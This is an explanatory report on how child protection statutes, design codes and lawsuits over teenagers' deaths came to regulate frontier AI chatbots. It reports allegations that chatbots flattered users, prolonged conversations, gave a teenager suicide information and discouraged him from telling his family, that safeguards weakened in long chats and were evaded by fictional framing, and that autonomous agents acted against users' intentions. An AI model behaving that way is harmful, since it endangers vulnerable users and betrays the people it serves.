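# Child Protection Law as an Unplanned Channel of Frontier AI Regulation

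## How laws written to protect children came to govern AI models

Child protection law for the internet consists of the statutes, regulatory codes and court claims whose stated purpose is to protect people under 18, or under a lower age such as 13, from harm online. Its older parts deal with websites, pornography and social media. In the past few years it has also come to apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that train them. Those companies offer their models to the public as chatbots, which children use. As a result, laws and lawsuits about children now determine much of how the models answer young users, what the companies keep of the conversations, and how the companies check who is using the chatbots.

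A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot offered for many tasks, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A companion chatbot is one that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, such as Replika or Character.AI, which offer personas for friendship or romance. Several legal definitions of a companion chatbot are broad enough to include general-purpose assistants. A chatbot's operator is the company that makes it available to the public, whether or not that company trained the underlying model. Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age, from asking for a birthdate to checking a passport.

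### Two bodies of law

Frontier AI laws target severe risks from the most capable models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are broadly similar, but only the Illinois law adds yearly audits by an independent third party, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, summarises the "catastrophic risks" covered by the Illinois law as mass casualties or property damage that a model helps cause through weapons assistance, autonomous attacks or escape from its developer's control. A developer could meet most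 of these laws' requirements without changing how its chatbot responds to an ordinary teenager.

Child protection laws regulate the product and the person using it, typically by requiring some form of age assurance, protective default settings, and limits on content and design. California's Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, includes all of these in unusual detail. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from doing fourteen listed things with children, including encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest and using disproportionate flattery (CalMatters, 2026). The law also requires a risk assessment before release and an independent audit every two years. These requirements look a little like those in the Illinois statute, but the auditor under Adam's Law examines whether the operator protects children from physical, financial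 and severe psychological harm, intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination.

The laws also differ in whom they cover. SB 53 applies to large developers of frontier models, while Adam's Law applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California, with a few exceptions. A small company that builds a companion app on another firm's model can therefore fall under Adam's Law alone, and a frontier developer with a popular assistant can fall under both.

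### In what sense the channel is unplanned

The older statutes assume that a service holds a stock of material that someone can inspect. More than twenty American states require age checks for pornography sites, and most of those laws apply once a set share of a site's content, typically a third, is pornographic. A chatbot has no such stock because it generates each reply on the spot, in response to what the user has typed. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) argues that this makes percentage thresholds meaningless for chatbots and advance screening impossible.

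Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 has no percentage threshold, but it also fits chatbots poorly. The regulator, Ofcom, has confirmed that the Act applies to some chatbots. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Those criteria suit a law about user posts, search engines and pornography, but they have little to do with whether a long private conversation is good for a child. In January 2026 a technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government was still exploring how chatbots interact with the Act (Parallel Parliament, *Internet*, 2026).

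The American lawsuits over teenagers' deaths rely on product liability, an even older body of law that holds manufacturers responsible for defective design or missing warnings. It reached chatbots without any new legislation.

Meanwhile, children had started using chatbots. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September 2026. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), by the online safety education group Children of the Digital Age, reports that 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Among those users, 53% said they used chatbots for schoolwork or homework and 9% for company or someone to talk to; children could give several reasons. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* adds that 35% of the child users used a chatbot daily and that 64% of adults had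 used one. Telecompaper gives the 81% figure for ages 11 to 17 rather than 8 to 17, and the headline of Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) does not show which age range is correct.

These numbers depend heavily on the question asked. A separate Ofcom report, covered by the news site DIGIT, put the share of 8- to 17-year-olds who use AI at 56%. For the United States, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 65% of 9- to 17-year-olds had ever used AI in their free time, based on a nationally representative survey of 1,211. More than a third of the 9-year-olds had done so, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be 13. The figures differ most on companionship. Ofcom's is 9%, while the criminologist Sameer Hinduja cites a national American study in which 60% of teenage users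 turned to conversational AI for friendship. Neither figure is a rate of emotional dependence, and Ofcom's survey does not measure harm at all. The British data support the narrower claim that far more children use chatbots for homework than for company. A rule about companionship that covers assistants will also apply to those homework sessions.

The newer statutes are broad in the same way. California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines the product by what it can do. The system must give human-like responses, be "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and be able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Adam's Law keeps this definition. Because it tests capability rather than marketing, the lawyers Eichen and Leong write in *Adam's Law* (2026), the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. *SB 1119* (2026), the staff analysis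 of the bill that became Adam's Law for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, had already stated that ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots, because many such systems speak in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and flatter their users.

The GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved unanimously in April 2026, would bar minors from "AI companions". Hinduja (2026), in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*, argues that the bill's definition covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because one branch requires a persistent persona and every named assistant has one. That reading is contestable because the same branch also requires the chatbot to present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity, and a court might well find that a plain assistant does not. The other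 branch is looser. It covers a chatbot that engages in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user" in a way that simulates a relationship or emotional interaction, so a teenager who mentions a bad day could help bring an assistant within the definition.

Much of the new legislation also draws directly on social media law. Hinduja points out that Connecticut legislators put their chatbot provisions into a bill against "youth social media addiction". CBS News reported in *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids* (2026) that Newsom signed California's chatbot and social media measures together. When a phone or app store cannot provide a user's age to a chatbot's operator, Adam's Law uses the age standard in the state's 2024 social media statute.

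There is evidence that some of this was planned. Encode, an advocacy group, was one of three organisations behind SB 53, and it also supported the bill that became Adam's Law while asking for a stronger version. Early in 2026, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, joined OpenAI to propose a California ballot measure on chatbots. They dropped it after other advocates criticised it, but the Assembly committee described the later bill as an attempt to build on the measure's framework, so a frontier developer helped shape the bill's design.

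Some advocates say openly that they want child safety rules to have wider effects. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media argues that AI products, like car seats, should pass safety tests before children use them, and that this testing would benefit many people besides children. The article suggests that such testing, if broadly applied, could help with dangers such as weapons development and loss of control. Weiss also credits concern about children with bringing safety into an AI debate otherwise focused on the race against China. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, welcomes the attention but worries about a patchwork of laws that target different risks in different ways. Brundage would prefer federal transparency and auditing rules for frontier companies, with risks to children covered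 as part of that framework.

"Unplanned" therefore describes the older laws well, but the California laws of 2026 only in part. By then legislators knew that their definition covered the leading assistants, and they meant to regulate those assistants to protect children. Some of their allies hoped the laws would do more. But the harms named in Adam's Law are harms to a child, and the law affects frontier companies' general conduct, record-keeping and age checks because its definition covers so many products.

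### One session, three points of contact

Suppose a 15-year-old in California opens a general-purpose assistant on a phone in autumn 2027, after most of Adam's Law has taken effect, and the assistant counts as a companion chatbot.

The app first receives an age signal from the phone's operating system, which collected the user's age at setup. The signal places the user in the 13 to 15 bracket, and from then on the law treats the operator as knowing the user's age range. An operator that would rather not determine ages can instead apply the child protections to everyone, including adults.

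The model does not draw on earlier conversations unless a parent has turned on memory, which is off by default. An exception lets 16- and 17-year-olds return to stored conversations, but it does not cover a 15-year-old. Each session ends after one hour, and total use is limited to two hours a day, unless a parent has changed the limits. If the student moves from algebra to a falling-out with a friend, the model may respond, but the operator must take reasonable measures to keep it from claiming to have feelings, encouraging the student to rely on it for emotional support or attempting a diagnosis.

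Although the statute stops the model from using past conversations, it requires the company to keep some of them. If the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm and notifies a parent through a linked account, it must preserve for at least three years any record of conversation that indicates the risk, and it may not delete the account during that time.

Other instruments touch the same three points in different proportions. Seven cases show the range:

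| Case | Instrument and date | Who enforces it | What it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lawsuits | Product liability and related claims over harm to teenagers, since 2024 | Families and state attorneys general, through the courts | Model behaviour, crisis response, parental controls |
| Design codes | UK Children's Code (2020) and American state counterparts | UK data protection regulator; state attorneys general | Default settings, use of children's data, risk assessments |
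| COPPA | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (1998); amended rule (2025) | Federal Trade Commission; state attorneys general | Parental consent and data of children under 13 |
| California | SB 243 (in force 2026); Adam's Law (most duties from July 2027) | Public prosecutors; private lawsuits | Model behaviour, age assurance, records, audits |
| Other states and Congress | New York (2025) and Colorado (2026) chatbot laws; GUARD Act (a bill) | State attorneys general; federal authorities too under the GUARD Act | Crisis protocols, age assurance, access for minors |
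| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act (2023; child safety duties in force 2025) | Ofcom | Age assurance and harmful content, for some chatbots |
| Australia | Under-16 social media rule (in force December 2025); codes covering AI companions (March 2026) | eSafety Commissioner | Age assurance, access to accounts, sexual and self-harm content |

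## The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths: Character.AI and OpenAI

Two lawsuits set the pattern for American claims against chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The case ended in a settlement. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their case, which concerns the general-purpose assistant ChatGPT, is still pending. No jury has heard either case, so most public knowledge of the teenagers' conversations with the chatbots comes from the families' complaints.

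### What the families allege

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised Garcia's account. Sewell downloaded Character.AI in April 2023 and talked mainly with characters modelled on figures from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were romantic and sexual. Over the following months he withdrew from his family and left a school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 they confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged affectionate messages with one of the characters, and died by suicide.

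Garcia also sued Google. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built a conversational model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 to start Character.AI. In August 2024 Google rehired them as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license the startup's model. Garcia used this history to argue that Google, a frontier developer, shared responsibility for a much smaller company's app.

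According to his parents' amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine began by asking ChatGPT about geometry and chemistry homework in September 2024, and within months he was writing to it about anxiety and numbness. His use grew from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours by March 2025. The Raines allege that ChatGPT, then running the model GPT-4o, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family see his distress. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. According to the Raines, no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted them before Adam died on April 11, 2025.

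OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 response, it argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. It also said that he had found information elsewhere, had got around the safeguards by presenting his questions as fiction, and had broken the terms of service. Much of this is compatible with the parents' account, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a hotline and still continue the conversation each time.

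### How a conversational habit becomes a design

In their original complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the Raines sued under both strict product liability and negligence, in each case for defective design and missing warnings. Strict liability makes a company liable for harm caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care, whereas negligence requires the plaintiff to show that it didn't. The Raines also brought a claim under California's unfair competition law, a wrongful death claim for their own loss, and a survival action to recover for what Adam suffered before he died.

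Strict liability requires a product, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its court filings, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In 2023, a California judge dismissed even a negligent design claim against Meta after finding that Facebook was more like a service than a product. In an *Order granting and denying in part* the same year, the federal judge in charge of the social media addiction lawsuits declined to rule on whole platforms at once and instead considered whether each disputed function was a product.

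That method suits claims about chatbots. A single harmful reply is weak evidence of a design, because the same model might have answered differently a minute later. Plaintiffs therefore look for patterns across many conversations, then for a company decision that explains them. The Raines point to GPT-4o's persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, tendency to flatter and agree, prompts to keep talking and constant availability. Garcia (2025), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, likewise objected to memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

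The Raines' best evidence that OpenAI chose to have ChatGPT continue conversations about self-harm is the company's Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. They allege that ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm when it launched in 2022. In May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced that rule with guidance to let users "feel heard" and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it moved suicide and self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care. If the allegation is accurate, ChatGPT's habit of staying in the conversation can be traced to a dated decision by OpenAI, much like an engineer's decision to leave out a safety catch.

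The same guidance told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm, and to offer crisis resources where appropriate. OpenAI could therefore defend the change as a judgment that flatly refusing would abandon someone in distress. In a design defect case, a jury would typically decide whether that judgment was reasonable.

California has two tests for a defective design, and the Raines say GPT-4o fails both. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. The Raines argue that no parent would expect a homework tool to become a teenager's confidant and then discuss methods of suicide. Under the second, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, taking into account whether the maker had a safer alternative. The Raines point out that ChatGPT already refused some copyright requests automatically, so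 OpenAI knew how to build such a block.

The weak point in this argument is that no one can say much about why a model produces particular words. The National Law Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that developers have no precise idea why a generative system makes the choices it does. A plaintiff who cannot trace a reply to a cause will struggle to prove that a different design would have prevented it. This is a much bigger problem for claims about traits that emerge from training, such as flattery, than for claims about memory, session limits or an automatic shutdown, because engineers can turn those features on and off and test the result. Plaintiffs may therefore have more success challenging such features than the model's personality.

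A failure-to-warn claim avoids most of this difficulty. The plaintiff has to show that the maker knew or could have known of a danger and did not disclose it. The Raines say OpenAI did not warn teenagers or parents that users could become dependent on ChatGPT or that its safeguards weakened in long conversations.

Besides money, the Raines want a court order under their unfair competition claim that would require OpenAI to verify users' ages, provide parental controls, keep auditable records of where its training data came from, and make ChatGPT automatically end conversations about self-harm. They also want OpenAI to delete models and training data built from minors' conversations that it obtained without proper safeguards. Granting the deletion request in full could force OpenAI to withdraw a frontier model, which SB 53 does not require of developers that meet its documentation requirements.

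### What a plaintiff must prove about causation

A defect creates liability only if it caused the harm. The Raines plead that each defect was a "substantial factor" in Adam's death, which is California's usual test for causation. A substantial factor need not be the only cause, so Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts would not defeat the claim on their own. They do give a jury reason to ask how much the chatbot contributed to his death.

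The plaintiffs also have to link the death to the defect they allege. If the defect is the missing shutdown, they must persuade a jury that ending the conversations would probably have changed what happened, even though Adam, by OpenAI's account, also used another AI platform and a website about suicide. If it is the missing warning, they must show that his parents would have seen a warning and acted on it. His parents say they would have monitored or prevented his use.

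American courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, so much of the amended complaint concerns what OpenAI could foresee. The Raines cite the moderation flags, warnings from the company's own safety staff, and OpenAI's admission that safeguards can degrade over many turns. A jury would also have chat logs, whereas in most suicide cases it must guess what influenced the person. But the logs cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot, and Sewell's therapist had attributed his decline to something else.

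### The Garcia ruling of May 2025

Character Technologies, its founders and Google asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's case before any evidence came in. They argued mainly that the First Amendment barred all of the claims and that Character.AI was not a product. Many earlier cases supported the free speech argument. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, quotes the motion's claim that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product suits over harmful media, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The defendants also invoked users' right to receive speech, since Garcia wanted a court order that would change how the chatbots work.

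On May 21, 2025, Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output is speech "at this stage", in words quoted by the Free Speech Center. According to Futurism, she faulted the defendants for not explaining why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output, so her ruling was narrower than some of the coverage suggested. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman noted that even the heading of that section of the ruling includes "at this stage".

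Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that, on the other argument, the judge separated allegations about content, such as the sexual nature of some conversations, from allegations about design choices. She then treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that the claims came from defects in the app. The ruling did not cover "ideas or expressions within the app", a limit quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She reasoned that particular conversations may have hurt Sewell, but that the alleged design defects made those conversations possible.

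That reasoning is hard to limit, because every chatbot reply depends on the chatbot's design, so a plaintiff could restate almost any complaint about words as a complaint about design. A later court might distinguish the two by asking whether the plaintiff can describe the defect without quoting the chatbot. A failure to check ages or to end a conversation would meet that test, but a declaration of love from a fictional queen probably would not.

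Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the product claims proceed, including those against Google. Two free speech advocates objected to the ruling. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that she got the First Amendment question wrong. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), calls her analysis cursory and says the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades.

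The ruling has almost no binding force. At this stage a judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decide only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death. Other trial judges, including those in her own district, are free to disagree with her, and she applied Florida law on product liability. Defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as FIRE explains. In July 2025 Conway denied the request for permission to appeal, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

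### The settlements, and where Raine stands

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and several other families on confidential terms. The settlements ended the dispute before an appeals court could decide whether chatbot output is speech, whether a chatbot is a product, and whether a company like Google is legally responsible for a startup it funds and supplies. Other plaintiffs cite Conway's order, but other judges do not have to follow it.

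Unlike a statute, a settlement also binds only the companies that sign it. When its terms are secret, competitors and regulators cannot tell whether those companies agreed to change their products as well as pay.

The Raines have not settled. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a February 3 order, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court placed their case in a coordinated proceeding with eleven other suits against OpenAI, over the Raines' opposition and with OpenAI's support. Murphy put all twelve cases on hold until a trial judge was assigned, and in the meantime barred discovery motions and further challenges to the complaints. He set no trial date. In May, the National Law Review wrote that the coordinated cases would still have to address the product, speech and design questions.

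Most of the people in this group of cases are adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), from a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes a breakdown of the eight cases in the original petition. Five involve deaths, two of minors (aged 16 and 17) and three of adults (aged 23, 26 and 48). The petition makes the same complaints about ChatGPT's memory, flattery and human-like mannerisms in all eight. If the court finds that one of those features is a design defect, the finding will rest partly on teenagers' deaths and will apply to a product that hundreds of millions of adults use.

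The free speech question has meanwhile come up in a case that does not involve a child. A widow has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

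### The states join in

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on these grounds. Catenaa's *OpenAI Probed by US State AGs on Wide Range of Topics* notes that the suit also named the chief executive, Sam Altman. On June 12, New York's attorney general served the company with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* lists its subjects, including how ChatGPT keeps users engaged, how it treats minors, and its sycophancy, or tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would "engage constructively", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

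Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts, but the states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The central charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and of making too little effort to find out which users are children. Much of this repeats what states had argued against Meta, which reached a large settlement in August 2026.

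A deception claim is easier to prove in one important respect, because it depends on what OpenAI said and whether that was true. A state does not have to show that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The examples of harm, including suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice, serve as evidence that the safety claims were false.

It also lets the states bring in matters that have little to do with children. They cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research as proof of a safety façade. They also cite its recent admissions about autonomous agents that acted against their users' intentions, and Iowa brings a separate count over how the company tests such agents. These are subjects of frontier AI law, but they appear in the same state court complaints as the 12+ age rating in an app store. How much weight the courts will give them is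 uncertain, since a broken promise about safety research may not have misled anyone choosing a homework app.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. With Florida's suit, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel, and they may well rule on them differently.

### Did the lawsuits cause the changes?

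The companies changed their products while these cases were under way, and often within days of a filing.

| Date | Lawsuit or official action | Company change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | | Character.AI's app loses its rating as suitable from age 12 |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies and Google | Character.AI announces protections for minors the same day |
| May 21, 2025 | Conway lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | |
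| August 26, 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI publishes a post on users in crisis the same day |
| September 2025 | Garcia and the Raines testify in the Senate | OpenAI announces parental controls |
| October 2025 | The Raines amend their complaint | Altman says ChatGPT's mental health restrictions will loosen; Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |
| November 6, 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | |
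| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google settle | |
| February 3, 2026 | Judge Murphy coordinates twelve suits against OpenAI | |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI; 42 states issue a subpoena | |
| October 14, 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | |

The changes closest in time to the lawsuits are weaker evidence of the suits' influence than they look. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that OpenAI published its post on the day the Raines filed. Designing and testing new safeguards takes more than a day, so at least some of that work probably began before the filing. The change to Character.AI's age rating came two months before Garcia sued.

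Other pressures were building over the same months. Journalists were reporting on users who became delusional after long conversations, the Senate held its hearing, and California was finishing SB 243. The Raines attribute the parental controls to "public backlash" and dismiss them as cosmetic. A court has less reason to order changes to a product that the company has already fixed, so the Raines have an interest in playing down the controls and OpenAI has an interest in promoting them.

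On October 14, 2025, while the Raines' case was pending, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health and could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". He also promised erotica for verified adults. A company driven mainly by fear of liability would probably not have announced this during the lawsuit. More plausibly, OpenAI was separating its users by age, with tighter rules for teenagers and looser ones for everyone else.

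Judging by the sequence of events, the lawsuits very likely affected when the companies acted and what they announced. Character.AI made the most drastic change in the table, its decision about under-18s, when several bereaved families were suing it and it had already lost its motion to dismiss. Public evidence can't separate the effect of the suits from that of the press coverage and the coming legislation. Internal documents might, and discovery in the coordinated cases could reveal them, which is one reason a settlement there would be a loss for anyone trying to learn from these events.

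### Section 230 and chatbot output

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most civil claims over content that someone else provided, and it has shielded social media companies from lawsuits for decades. Conway's order in Garcia did not settle whether it also protects chatbot companies, because the main defences there were free speech and the claim that the app was not a product. TNW (2026), a technology news site, therefore overstates the position when it reports that courts have already rejected Section 230 as a defence for chatbots. The National Law Review treats it as an argument that AI companies may still make. In *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, a lawyer who writes as The Innovation Attorney expected in mid-2026 that the first court to decide the question would set the terms for the whole industry.

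The dispute is over who provides the words. The better argument seems to be that the company does, because the sentence that reaches the user did not exist until the company's system composed it. A company could argue that its model only recombines text that other people wrote, in response to what a user typed. Character.AI is a harder case because its users write and share descriptions for custom characters, but Garcia alleged that the characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data.

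Plaintiffs have also learned to frame their claims to avoid Section 230. Social media lawsuits increasingly target features such as endless scrolling rather than posts, and plaintiffs have begun to win with this approach. TNW reports that in March 2026 juries in New Mexico and California found Meta and Google liable over harm to minors and awarded a combined $381 million. Claims about a chatbot's memory or its lack of a shutdown feature also target product design. The states' deception claims are even further from Section 230, because they concern what OpenAI itself told parents about ChatGPT.

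## Age-appropriate design codes and the first chatbots they reached

An age-appropriate design code sets standards for building any online service that children are likely to use. It requires the company to assess the risks before launch, whereas a lawsuit usually begins after a child has been harmed. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote the first such code with apps, games and social media in mind. In 2023 the ICO began investigating a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology.

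### How the UK Children's Code works

The Children's Code took effect in September 2020, and companies had a year to adapt. It explains how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to children. The GDPR is the EU's law on personal data, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The ICO and the courts must take the code into account, although it is not itself a law, and a company that ignores it will struggle to show that it complies with the GDPR. Serious breaches of the GDPR carry fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

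The ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022) sets out the code's 15 standards. They cover services "likely to be accessed by children", meaning people under 18, and the ICO reads "likely" as more probable than not. Even a service aimed at adults comes under the code once children make up a substantial group of its users. Given how many British children use chatbots, a general-purpose assistant could hardly claim to be exempt. A service that is unsuitable for children can avoid the code by keeping them out. A service that admits them can either establish users' ages with a certainty that matches the risks or apply the standards to everyone.

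The first standard makes the best interests of the child "a primary consideration" in design. The phrase comes from the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child. Companies may still pursue profit, but the ICO thinks their commercial interests are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy. Settings must offer high privacy by default unless the company can show a compelling reason for a different default. Optional uses of personal data, including personalisation, must stay off until the child turns them on. The code also bans "nudge techniques" that lead children to hand over unnecessary data or weaken their privacy settings, such as a large "yes" button beside a small "no".

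Before launch, the company must complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). In it, the company describes what the service does with personal data, explains why that is necessary, rates the likelihood and severity of harm to children, and lists measures to reduce it. The ICO's list of harms extends beyond privacy to compulsive use, lost sleep, social anxiety and the undermining of parental authority. If a high risk remains after these measures, the company must consult the ICO before going ahead.

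### Which standards fit a chatbot

The code probably fits memory better than any other chatbot feature. A chatbot that recalls earlier conversations is using personal data to personalise its replies, so memory should normally be off by default. A company could argue that memory is part of its core service, for which it need not offer a setting, but the ICO warns that it will look "very carefully" at such claims. Under the code, data-driven features that make it hard for children to leave are also likely to breach the GDPR's fairness principle. A companion chatbot that used its record of a teenager's loneliness to prolong a conversation could therefore be in breach. The code also requires companies to uphold their own published rules, including age limits, so a chatbot with a minimum age of 13 and many nine-year-old users has a compliance problem.

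The ban on nudging fits chatbots less well, since it covers only choices about data and privacy. A chatbot could flatter a child or press the child to keep talking without breaking it. The ICO also says that it does not regulate content, so a reply describing a method of suicide does not in itself fall under the code. A company is responsible for content it recommends using a child's data, but that rule is framed around feeds of existing videos or posts and would have to be read somewhat broadly to cover a generated reply.

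The code also has an odd exemption for services that specifically offer counselling to children. It still covers general wellbeing apps, and an assistant that a teenager happens to use as a counsellor therefore remains within the code.

With so many harms outside the other standards, much depends on the DPIA, which at least requires the company to think about them.

### Snap's My AI

Snap launched My AI, a chatbot inside its messaging app Snapchat, for paying subscribers on February 27, 2023, and for all UK users on April 19. Snap sent each message to OpenAI with some of the user's earlier messages, information such as their age group and city, and instructions on how to answer. Before the wider launch, about 35.5% of My AI's average daily users in the UK were aged 13 to 17, according to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024).

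When the ICO asked informally to see the DPIA, Snap declined, calling it a "live document". After a formal demand, Snap provided four versions, the first dated three days before launch. In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that none of them met the GDPR's requirements. It proposed to order Snap to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it had written an adequate DPIA.

The early versions did not explain how My AI used conversations for advertising or how long Snap kept different kinds of data. They did not address whether people would tell a generative chatbot more than they would type into a search box. They gave one-word risk ratings without reasons. The two versions written before the two launches described the risks as "compounded" for teenagers but listed no extra measures to protect them. Snap had also counted a warning against sharing sensitive information as a safeguard,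 but then removed that warning from the notice users saw when they first opened My AI.

In all four versions, Snap recorded the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and "accepted". If that rating was correct, Snap should have consulted the ICO before launch. Snap replied that it had meant "medium", and a senior executive signed a witness statement confirming this. The ICO accepted the explanation but noted that nobody had caught the error in four rounds of a process that Snap called "careful, thorough and rigorous".

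In November 2023 Snap submitted a fifth DPIA. It traced the data step by step through Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft (which supplied the advertisements) and assessed My AI against each of the code's 15 standards. It identified seven main risks, one of which was that teenagers might rely on My AI for emotional support and become isolated. For each risk, Snap explained which alternative safeguards it had considered and rejected. In May 2024 the ICO decided that this version complied with the GDPR and closed the case without a penalty.

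Snap changed the product less than the paperwork. It rewrote My AI's opening notice to tell teenagers to speak to an adult if they were unsure about an answer, and it gave parents a switch to turn My AI off. But Snap had told the ICO in July 2023, before the provisional finding, that it was already passing teenagers' age group to OpenAI. The ICO declined to endorse Snap's conclusions, including the doubtful claim that people would be "more tentative" with My AI than with ordinary search services. It checked that Snap had considered the question but did not decide whether its answer was correct.

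The decision treats OpenAI as a supplier that processed data on Snap's behalf, so Snap alone had to write the assessment, even though OpenAI's model generated the replies. When it closed the case, the ICO warned the industry to deal with the data protection risks of generative AI before bringing products to market (*We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks*, 2024).

British law has since become somewhat firmer. Section 81 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added "children's higher protection matters" to the UK GDPR, according to DLA Piper's *Protecting children online* (2026). Since February 5, 2026, services that children are likely to use must consider these matters when choosing technical and organisational measures, according to NI Business Info's *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*. Mondaq lists the matters as how best to protect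 and support children, their lower awareness of the risks of data processing, and their different needs at different ages. The ICO updated its general guidance on children's data in May 2026 to reflect the change.

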